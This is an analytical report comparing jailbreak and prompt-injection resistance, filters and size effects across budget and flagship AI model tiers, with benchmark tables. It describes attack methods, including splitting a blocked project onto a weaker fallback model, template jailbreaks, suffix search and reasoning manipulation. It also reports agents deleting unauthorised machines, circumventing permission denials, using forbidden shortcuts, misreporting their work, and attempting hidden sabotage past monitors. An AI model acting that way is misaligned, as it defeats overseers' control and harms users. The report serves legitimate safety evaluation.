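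The fall from 10% to zero is a good result against one known attack, but it was measured on Sol with Sol's filters. Luna has different filters, so the result doesn't carry over to it. It doesn't guarantee Sol's safety either. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours, although it could see the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks reported to it, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't break these findings down by tier.

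Some of the omissions apply to the whole family. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic includes in its own. OpenAI's document is already shorter, and a smaller part of it covers Luna.

### Retrying a blocked prompt on a weaker model

Sol's cybersecurity filters block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They also interfere with legitimate work, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI does not say which model this is.

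There is a reasonable case for this. A weaker model can often answer well enough when the filter blocks a harmless question by mistake, and it is less likely to be able to carry out a task that the filter was right to block. Users could already switch models by hand, so the option mainly adds convenience. An easy way around false alarms also lets a provider make its strictest filter stricter with less inconvenience to users.

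The argument holds only if the fallback model is too weak to matter, but OpenAI treated even Luna as High capability. If Luna takes over, the prompt moves from the tier with the most filters to the one with the fewest. The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor would still apply, so a plainly dangerous request should be blocked again. A long project would be harder to stop if Sol's filters block only a few of its steps. Someone could do most of the work on Sol and the blocked steps on a weaker model, and testing each model separately would not measure what the two can do together. Account reviews might catch this, since a block followed by a retry is easy to look for. OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by naming the fallback model and testing it together with Sol.

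### August: new versions of Sol and Luna

On 6 August OpenAI replaced the everyday models in ChatGPT. Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of Sol, and people on the free and Go plans got a different default model. That default is evidently Luna, since the card covers only Sol and Luna. Free users' ordinary chats therefore moved to the tier with the fewest filters. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, so two versions of each model were in service at once.

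OpenAI ran the August safety tests at each model's lowest reasoning setting, because most ChatGPT use happens there. Several of the gaps between the tiers changed direction:

| Test | Sol, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.708 | 0.585 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Long conversations about self-harm | 0.856 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.937 |
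| Hacking requests from real use | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.974 |

The models, the settings and probably some of the prompts changed between the two months, so scores can be compared fairly only within each month. Sol led on gore in July but trailed by ten points in August. On biology and hacking, Luna went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. If price or size determined these scores, the order should have been more stable. The July gaps in refusals seem to reflect particular versions, or noise, more than tier.

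Luna's August results are less complete than Sol's. OpenAI writes that both models resist prompt injection about as well as earlier ones, but its table gives a score only for Sol. It also concluded that neither model was near the Critical threshold in biology, but published results on those tests only for Sol. The conclusion is still fairly safe for Luna, which would have to score several times higher than Sol to change it. Sol identified the working protein in 5% of cases, against a threshold of 30%, and beat a standard DNA design tool 13% of the time, against a threshold of 90%.

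### GPT-6 Luna and the jailbreak gap

The best direct evidence on how OpenAI's tiers resist jailbreaks came with the next generation. In September OpenAI put Astra above Sol as the flagship, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of them come from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. These are the percentages of attacks that each model resisted, again with the outside filters off:

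| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Hacking | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The budget model of September did far better than the flagship of July, partly because the attackers designed the prompts to work on older models. Comparing models within GPT-6 is fairer, and there the more expensive models mostly did better. Attacks on severe biology topics succeeded 27% of the time against Luna and 1.8% against Astra, a difference far larger than chance could explain. Hacking was an exception, since Luna resisted more of those attacks than GPT-6 Sol did.

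When OpenAI asked for severe biological help without a jailbreak, Astra and GPT-6 Sol responded safely 99.8% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 98.5%. The gap between Astra and Luna was only 1.3 points on these direct requests, compared with 25 points when jailbreaks were used. Similar refusal scores for the GPT-5.6 models therefore don't show that they are equally hard to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Luna may also have been easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI left it out of this table.

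OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse. The biology tests support this, as Luna refused 4.2% of harmless questions, compared with 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.2% for Astra. More attacks also succeeded against Luna, so its judgement of what is dangerous seems less precise, as Haiku 4.5's did on coding requests.

GPT-6 Luna, the easiest of these models to jailbreak, also has the fewest filters. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so Luna has no activation classifiers. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, has them, along with a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

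Luna's lower ability is again the main argument that this is acceptable, and the argument is strong for hacking. When OpenAI tested whether the models could write working attacks for recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in at most 5.5%, and Luna in none. The models are closer in biology, so Luna's extra weakness to jailbreaks deserves the most attention there. On questions about fixing virology experiments, Luna scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Sol 50.6%, both well above the 31% threshold, though Luna was further behind on the other three tests.

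OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High-level tests. Google makes a similar argument when it clears Flash based on tests of Pro. OpenAI's argument is better supported because the company tested Luna directly on biology and published the scores. OpenAI also left Luna out of its tests of whether a model can control its written reasoning, noting that this was its usual practice, and it simulated internal coding work only with GPT-6 Sol.

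### When the larger model oversteps more

Tiers can also differ in how often an agent exceeds its instructions, and the cheaper model has often behaved better in this respect. During internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes part of Sol's tendency to overstep to its greater persistence at high reasoning effort.

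The September appendix compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna directly. In one test, an automatic reviewer denied an agent permission to run a command. Sol tried to get around the denial in 7.3% of runs and Luna in 4.3%, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. In another, OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and left a forbidden shortcut available. Sol tried to use it in 59.6% of cases and Luna in 19.7%.

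Low ability probably explains some of Luna's restraint, because a model can't take a shortcut it doesn't notice. In a later test, for example, GPT-6 Luna found a message board in only 76% of runs, while the other models found it in at least 96%. OpenAI had placed the board where agents could find it, with messages that appeared to come from other agents. In the runs where the models found the board, GPT-6 Luna never replied to the messages, while GPT-6 Sol replied in 26%. OpenAI based the reply rates only on those runs, which removes the most obvious effect of low ability, but Luna may still have understood less of what it found.

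Newer training has reduced most of these problems in both tiers. No GPT-6 model used the forbidden shortcut. Honesty improved more in the more expensive model. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so a little over three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

### The October updates and GPT-6.2

OpenAI has kept documenting its cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and obeying restrictions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 26 October and covers GPT-6.1 Terra under much the same headings. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page also lists an addendum for Luna dated 29 October. Counting the September appendix, Luna received three safety documents in under six weeks. Luna is sometimes better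 documented than Sol and Terra. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, which assesses how openly companies describe their training data, reports that OpenAI published a summary of that data for GPT-5.6 Luna. The assessors found none for Sol or Terra.

Frequent updates also make any ranking of the tiers short-lived. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes new versions of Astra and Sol, released on 17 November without a matching Luna. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that only Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement. In September Sol and Luna had the same ratings and differed by one kind of filter. By November Sol was rated one level higher in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had given it and Astra what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

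However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in both models during testing and partly made up for it by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. The fifteenfold gap between Astra and Luna on severe biology jailbreaks therefore applies to the September models. Getting a current figure would require running the same attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra and the latest Luna.

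## Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5: where a gap closed and where it remained

Anthropic (2026) tested the old and new versions of its cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, against the same recent attacks. The model report on Anthropic's Transparency Hub also compares Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a year after Haiku 4.5, with larger Claude models. The flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, came out two weeks before Haiku 5.5 and costs 40 times as much per token on short prompts. Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests about as often as Opus 5.5, but it is still easier to hijack, mainly when it operates a computer through the screen.

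### A better budget model and a more permissive flagship

One test is an update of the Claude Code test from Haiku 4.5's launch, with 61 harmful requests and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times. In another, the model controls a computer and gets 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1, in the last row, is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, but it has different safeguards and is offered only to approved customers.

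| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to about two coding requests and three or four computer-use tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. Its improvement over Haiku 4.5 is much less likely to be due to chance. In computer use, the improvement is 24 points, or about four standard errors.

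Haiku 5.5 also assisted with 98.9% of the permitted coding requests, while Haiku 4.5 refused about one in nine. A model that had only become stricter would have refused more of them. Haiku 5.5 improved on both the harmful and the permitted requests, so it has become better at telling them apart, which was Haiku 4.5's main weakness compared with Sonnet 4.5.

The gap closed partly because the flagship's refusal rate fell. In its July system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5, the previous Opus, refused 89.0% of the harmful coding requests and 93.75% of the computer-use tasks. Haiku 5.5 would have trailed that model by 11 points in computer use. The comparison between the two Opus models is not exact, because Anthropic averaged Opus 5's computer-use results with and without extended thinking, while Opus 5.5 always uses it. But Opus 5.5 refused 16 fewer of the 112 computer-use tasks, a drop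 too large to attribute to chance.

Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5.5 card that, of the models tested, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with permitted security work. Opus 5 had already helped with 99.8% of the permitted coding requests, so Opus 5.5 had almost no room to improve on that set. Any benefit to security professionals from fewer refusals must therefore come from work that the set doesn't cover.

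The retest also suggests that scores from different rounds of testing are not directly comparable. At launch, with its revised instructions, Haiku 4.5 refused 99% of an earlier, smaller set of malicious coding prompts, compared with 66.6% in the retest. Its over-refusal rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.02% to 3.05%, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic made the tests harder. With nearly the same system message as the Claude.ai website, Haiku 5.5 had an over-refusal rate of 0.82% and a harmless response rate of 99.71% on the newer test of ordinary messages.

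In long conversations, the two new models changed in different ways. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5, used through the API without a system message, did better than its predecessor on influence operations and surveillance but worse on weapons. Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on influence operations and surveillance. Testing only Opus 5.5 would therefore mislead a developer about where Haiku 5.5 is weak. Haiku 5.5 also had trouble with conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards.

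In a test on elections, a simulated user spent several messages trying to get each model to help with things like voter intimidation. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations through the API, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5. No recent Anthropic model scored higher than Haiku 5.5.

### How the 2026 injection benchmark works

The models still differ on prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan developed the main test with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies. The test builds on a public competition to hijack AI agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their team included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the companies whose models are being ranked helped shape the method.

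For the new benchmark, participants attacked frontier models in 28 scenarios based on realistic coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. They tried to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. After removing duplicates, Anthropic and its partners kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The main score is the attack success rate within 15 attempts. The Claude models ran with extended thinking and without the filters Anthropic adds to its products.

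This benchmark replaced Gray Swan's older one, which Anthropic had used for Haiku 4.5's launch and retired in June 2026 because its models had been at or near the maximum for several releases. These are the new results for Claude:

| Model | System card | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
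| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 7.1% |

Haiku 5.5 is a little worse than Sonnet 5 and close to Opus 4.8 (5.5%), the Opus model before Opus 5. But an attacker with 15 attempts is still seven times as likely to succeed against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5.

Anthropic ran the same attacks on the three GPT-5.6 tiers, and the success rate rose as the price fell, from 20.0% for Sol to 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Sol and Luna had scored within two points of each other on OpenAI's own injection test, which used known attacks. Stronger attacks and repeated attempts revealed a gap that the easier test missed. Anthropic tested the models through OpenAI's public service, where filters may have been running, so some of the gap could come from Luna's lighter protection.

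A single attack on Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. The successful attacks are therefore probably concentrated in a few scenarios where Sol is weak.

### Screens are the weak point

Haiku 5.5's overall 7.1% combines very different results. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when Haiku operated a graphical interface by viewing the screen and clicking. If the overall score is a weighted average of those three, screen-based work makes up between 15% and 29% of the test but accounts for at least half of the successful attacks.

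The 24.4% therefore probably rests on fewer than ten scenarios, and the exact number deserves little trust. The weakness itself is easier to believe, because a similar one showed up in July. Anthropic had tested Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 against attackers that refine their methods. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with thinking on and filters off:

| Setting | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
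|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| Screen-based computer use | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Web browsing | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5, the least capable of the three, was the hardest to hijack in coding and browsing but the easiest when working from screenshots. One possible reason is that the model has to judge from an image which text belongs to the user's task and which an outsider planted, and a smaller model may be worse at that. In browsing, attacks worked about 30 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5, a strong counterexample to the idea that more capable models are more resistant. With Anthropic's two strongest filters running, one that checks what the model reads and one that blocks dangerous actions, no browsing attack succeeded against any of the three.

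Haiku 5.5's weakness on screens matters because Anthropic promotes the model for browser use. A browsing agent can read a page's text or work from screenshots, and working from screenshots is closer to the setting in which Haiku did badly. The risk is probably acceptable when the agent fills in forms on a company's own website. If the agent visits unfamiliar pages while logged in to a bank account, the customer should turn on the filters or pay for Opus 5.5.

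Customers can also adjust how much Haiku 5.5 thinks through its effort setting, which is medium by default. Turning thinking off raised Sonnet 5's failure rate on screens from 2.25% to 6.04%, although it made Opus 4.8 safer in browsing. The 7.1% may therefore not apply to a company that runs Haiku at the lowest effort setting to save money.

### An attacker trained on earlier Claude models

Anthropic's second injection test uses Shade, a Gray Swan system that improves its attacks by learning from its failures. After training against earlier Claude models, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios, 40 in coding and 14 in computer use. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of the coding attempts and 19% of the computer-use attempts worked. Against Haiku 5.5, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of either kind worked, which Anthropic says is in line with its most advanced models.

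The improvement is real, but this test probably exaggerates it. Shade was trained to beat older models, which either included Haiku 4.5 or were closely related to it, while Haiku 5.5 was a new target. An attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 would probably do better, just as Shade did better against the models it was trained on.

The two tests also give different results for screens. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker would have only about a 1.5% chance of succeeding within 15 independent attempts, far below the 24.4% in the Gray Swan benchmark. The tests use different scenarios and different attackers. People found the benchmark's attacks, and they evidently found openings that Shade did not. The higher figure is safer to use for a security decision.

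Shade has advantages most criminals lack, though. It practises on the exact test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every failure.

### Haiku 4.5's launch results in hindsight

Haiku 4.5 looked resistant to prompt injection at launch, when 6.6% of individual attacks worked in Anthropic's largest internal test. A year later, an attacker could break the same unchanged model 83.2% of the time. Both results can be correct. With 15 independent attempts at the 6.6% rate, an attacker would succeed at least once 64% of the time, so counting repeated attempts could explain much of the difference. Stronger attacks could explain the rest, since the 2026 set contains only those that had already worked well across models.

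The launch results were also mostly good by comparison with other models, and the standard in 2025 was low. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test from that period in which Opus 4.5, the flagship that soon followed Haiku 4.5, beat models from Google and OpenAI. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Either model could rank among the best and still be unsafe to connect to a company's email.

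### Is it the tier or the generation?

Haiku 4.5 was both a budget model and an old one, and its 83.2% alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more. The best test would be to run Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the 2026 benchmark. The closest substitute is an earlier competition, described in Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, in which 1.3% of attacks succeeded against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

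These figures allow a rough estimate of Opus 4.5's resistance over 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, Haiku 4.5's 83.2% would mean that each attempt had about an 11% chance of success. If Opus 4.5's rate were 2.6 times lower, as in the competition, each attempt would succeed about 4.3% of the time, and an attacker would break it within 15 attempts in about 48% of cases. That figure could be well off, because the attacks differ and attempts aren't independent. But it would have to be wrong by a very large margin for Opus 4.5 to match Haiku 5.5's 7.1%.

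So a model's generation probably matters more than its tier. This is compatible with the results of Gray Swan's competition, in which a model's family predicted its resistance much better than its capability did. Among Claude models, however, the more capable ones were also more resistant.

Haiku 5.5 is still easier to attack than Opus 5.5, and the relative gap between the tiers may have widened. Attacks worked 2.6 times as often on Haiku 4.5 as on Opus 4.5, while an attacker with 15 attempts is about seven times as likely to break Haiku 5.5 as Opus 5.5. This is only a hint that the flagship improved faster, because the two measures differ and Opus 5.5's rate of 1.0% is low enough for chance to affect the ratio. The absolute gap is now six percentage points, which matters most to companies whose agents read thousands of outside documents a day.

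The choice is easy for anyone still using Haiku 4.5, because Haiku 5.5 is much harder to hijack. It is also much cheaper to run, even though the same text counts as more tokens in the new model. *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the average saving is 75%.

### Stricter protection against weapons misuse

Haiku 4.5 was released under ASL-2, without the protections against weapons misuse that Sonnet 4.5 had, but Haiku 5.5 has such protections. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 and runs automated filters designed to detect and block attempts to get this kind of help.

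Anthropic writes of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold, and it applies the protections as a precaution. The budget tier now gets the same precaution as the larger models.

Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the filters that Anthropic used for Opus 5, so the cheapest model is protected as heavily as one that costs 20 times as much. Opus 5.5 has broader filters, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Some biologists may therefore find that Haiku 5.5 answers a legitimate question that Opus 5.5 blocks.

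These filters matter more because Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in long conversations about weapons. If the model itself resists gradual persuasion less well, the filters have to catch more. The evaluators measured the decline with the production filters off, so the most useful additional figure would be how many of those conversations the filters stop.

As with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic used only automated tests to judge Haiku 5.5's ability with weapons, because it considered the model to be below the frontier. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. Skipping the human trials is easier to defend than it was for Haiku 4.5, because Haiku 5.5 has the CB-1 filters even if the tests missed something.

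The shortcut of comparing Haiku 5.5 with stronger models matters more for CB-2. Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5 is less able to help develop new weapons than Opus 5, and far less able than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Mythos 5.1. None of those models meets CB-2, so Anthropic concludes that Haiku 5.5 doesn't either. Google clears Flash models with the same kind of argument, which can fail if the cheaper model is stronger in a particular skill. Anthropic found one such case, in which Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

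Anthropic answers that Haiku struggled to turn its predictions into new sequences and to do longer, open-ended research. This is a good answer because it comes from testing Haiku directly, and predicting a property is a long way from developing a weapon. Even so, Anthropic relied partly on expert red-teamers to establish that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2. A short session with RNA design specialists would have been an inexpensive way to check the one area where the cheapest model led.

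### Lighter protection against hacking

Haiku 5.5 has stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but lighter ones than the other 5.5 models. Its safeguards allow more kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's do, but still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

The difference in ability is large enough to justify lighter hacking filters on Haiku 5.5. Pogorelec reports that, with safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed only 3.3%. Haiku 5.5 still poses some risk, since it ran its own code in four of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. But someone planning an attack would gain much more from a larger model. Matching protection to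 ability in each field, with full filters for known weapons and lighter ones for hacking, is more sensible than giving a cheap model lighter protection in every field.

Haiku 5.5 was also worse than Opus 5.5 at misbehaving in secret. Anthropic gave each model an ordinary job and tested whether it could also commit sabotage, such as leaving a secret entry point in a computer system, without an automated monitor detecting it. On one test, when the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's low rate partly to the monitor, which caught most of its attempts, and partly to Haiku often declining to try. Only the refusals are evidence of good training, and a more capable Haiku may be harder to catch.

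## Experiments on model size and jailbreak robustness

Attackers hijack Haiku 5.5 more often than Opus 5.5, but that doesn't show that small models are inherently easier to hijack. The two may also differ in training data and safety work, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. To isolate its effect, researchers test open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because developers such as Meta and Alibaba release the same model family in many sizes. If larger size itself makes a model harder to jailbreak, budget models start at a disadvantage, but if training matters more, a provider can close most of the gap while keeping the model cheap.

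### One test from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters

The widest recent comparison is by an independent researcher. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) and the largest with 671B. Each model received 400 harmful requests from public test sets, split evenly between cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment and topics close to weapons of mass destruction. It then received the same kinds of request wrapped in published jailbreak templates, which for instance tell the model to play a character without rules. An automatic judge counted an attack as successful if the model did what the harmful request asked. These are the percentages:

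| Model | Parameters | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with templates | Confused replies, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 21.6 |
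| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8 | 25.4 | 9.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 6.0 | 41.0 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, success fell steeply as size rose. The templates also seem to hurt small models far more than large ones, adding 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen and 11 for the largest. Most of that difference comes from where the models started. Pal therefore compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p*₁ is the success rate on plain requests and *p*₂ the rate with templates, the shift is

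*s* = ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)) − ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)).

Templates multiplied the odds of a successful jailbreak by between 6 and 18 for all twelve models, a log-odds shift of 1.7 to 2.9. The average shift was slightly larger for small models than for large ones (2.33 against 2.00), but that difference nearly vanishes if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies.

A roughly constant multiplier on the odds of failure can turn a small gap between sibling models on plain requests into a much larger one under jailbreaks. For example, if templates multiply the odds by ten, a model that fails on 1% of plain requests will fail on about 9% of requests wrapped in a template, while a model that fails on 5% will fail on about 34%, so the gap grows from four points to 25. A similar effect may explain why GPT-6 Luna and Astra were 1.3 points apart on direct biology requests and 25 points apart under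 jailbreaks. Pal's models still ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as they did with templates, so the plain test is useful for ranking models but badly understates the gaps between them.

Two models break the pattern. Jailbreaks succeeded against Phi-3.5-mini, Microsoft's 3.8B-parameter model, less than half as often as against the similar-sized Llama and Gemma models, and half as often as against a Qwen model nearly twice its size. Mixtral did much worse than the 70B models. Its score is less surprising because it uses only about 13B of its 47B parameters for each token. It is also the oldest model in the set.

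The two Gemini models are the only commercial models tested that come from the same provider. Template attacks succeeded four percentage points more often on Flash than on Pro, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. Flash may be slightly easier to jailbreak, or the difference may be due to chance.

### What else changed with size

Pal ran compressed versions of the models up to 7B on a single GPU, and reached the larger ones through hosted services that may apply their own filters. The biggest drop in the Qwen family, from 51.2% at 7B to 12.6% at 72B, therefore coincides with a change in how the models ran. Pal acknowledges the problem and says that running one model both ways would settle it.

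The models that ran locally give a cleaner comparison. Jailbreak success fell by 20 points between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models, a fourteenfold increase in size, and by 12 points between the 1B and 3B Llama models. Size, or something that changes with it within a family, probably helps against these templates. How much it helps between 7B and 72B is less certain. The larger Llama model comes from a different release than the two small ones, so the Qwen comparison is more reliable.

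The judge is a second source of error. Pal had one person recheck about 80 replies per model and measured that person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.91 for the largest Qwen model but 0.71 for the smallest. Small models often wrote confused replies that neither refused nor complied, and a judge can easily mistake such a reply for real help if it contains a few alarming phrases.

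Pal applied a harsh correction, subtracting every confused reply from the count of successes. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, against 16% for the large ones, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole size gap. Phi-3.5-mini's lead over similar-sized models also looks fairly solid after the correction, at 16.2% against 36.4% for the next best small model, although Pal calls this lead the least stable result.

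The method used to judge responses can badly distort a comparison between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3B to 14B parameters. A simple search for stock refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% for Llama 3 8B. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The phrase search missed refusals with curly apostrophes, which Llama 3.1 often used.

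Even a good judge model can give different verdicts on the same attack. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, collected ten verdicts on each attack and counted it as a success only if all ten said it had succeeded. Success rates dropped by 12 to 24 points, and the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge. With the larger of their two judges, the drop was also bigger when the model under attack was larger. The test used only ten prompts, so the exact figures are rough, but an effect like this could make large models look safer than they are.

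### Families in which larger models did no better

Pal's results are hard to reconcile with those of several other studies. HarmBench (2024), a standard set of jailbreak tests, tried 18 attack methods on 33 models and found no link between size and robustness within model families. It argued that training data and procedure mattered more. Most of the models had between 7B and 70B parameters, so HarmBench included few models as small as those that did worst in Pal's tests.

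In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models with at most 5B parameters, plus two larger ones for comparison, on 70 harmful questions. When asked directly, without a jailbreak, two 1.6B models in the StableLM family answered 76% and 61% of the questions, while the 12B model answered 19%.

The 12B model lost much of this advantage once the attackers used jailbreaks. A method that evolves handwritten templates succeeded against it 86% of the time, compared with 66% and 74% for the two 1.6B models. Across the 59 small models, size had almost no correlation with average attack success (rank correlation +0.11, where 0 means no relationship). Two of the more elaborate attacks succeeded clearly more often on larger models, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50.

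The trend can even run in the wrong direction within one series. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, tested five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model. These are the percentages of attacks that worked:

| Attack | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
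| Direct request | 34.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| Automated search for a suffix that triggers compliance | 33.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 55.3 |
| Manipulation of the model's written reasoning | 35.5 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| Key words drawn as pictures made of text | 32.8 | 40.9 | 27.4 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| Persuasion | 15.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

The decimals in the reported percentages are consistent with a test of 320 requests. If the test had that many requests, the rise from 33% to 55% under the suffix search is far larger than chance would produce, but the changes for direct requests and persuasion could be noise. The rise is also uneven, with a dip at 14B.

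The series is a poor guide to how size affects robustness in general because all five models had weak refusals. They answered more than a third of undisguised harmful requests, so the attacks had little safety training to overcome. The models also differ in more than size, since DeepSeek built the 8B model on Llama and the others on Qwen. Still, the series is a clear counterexample to the idea that a larger model must be safer than a smaller one from the same family.

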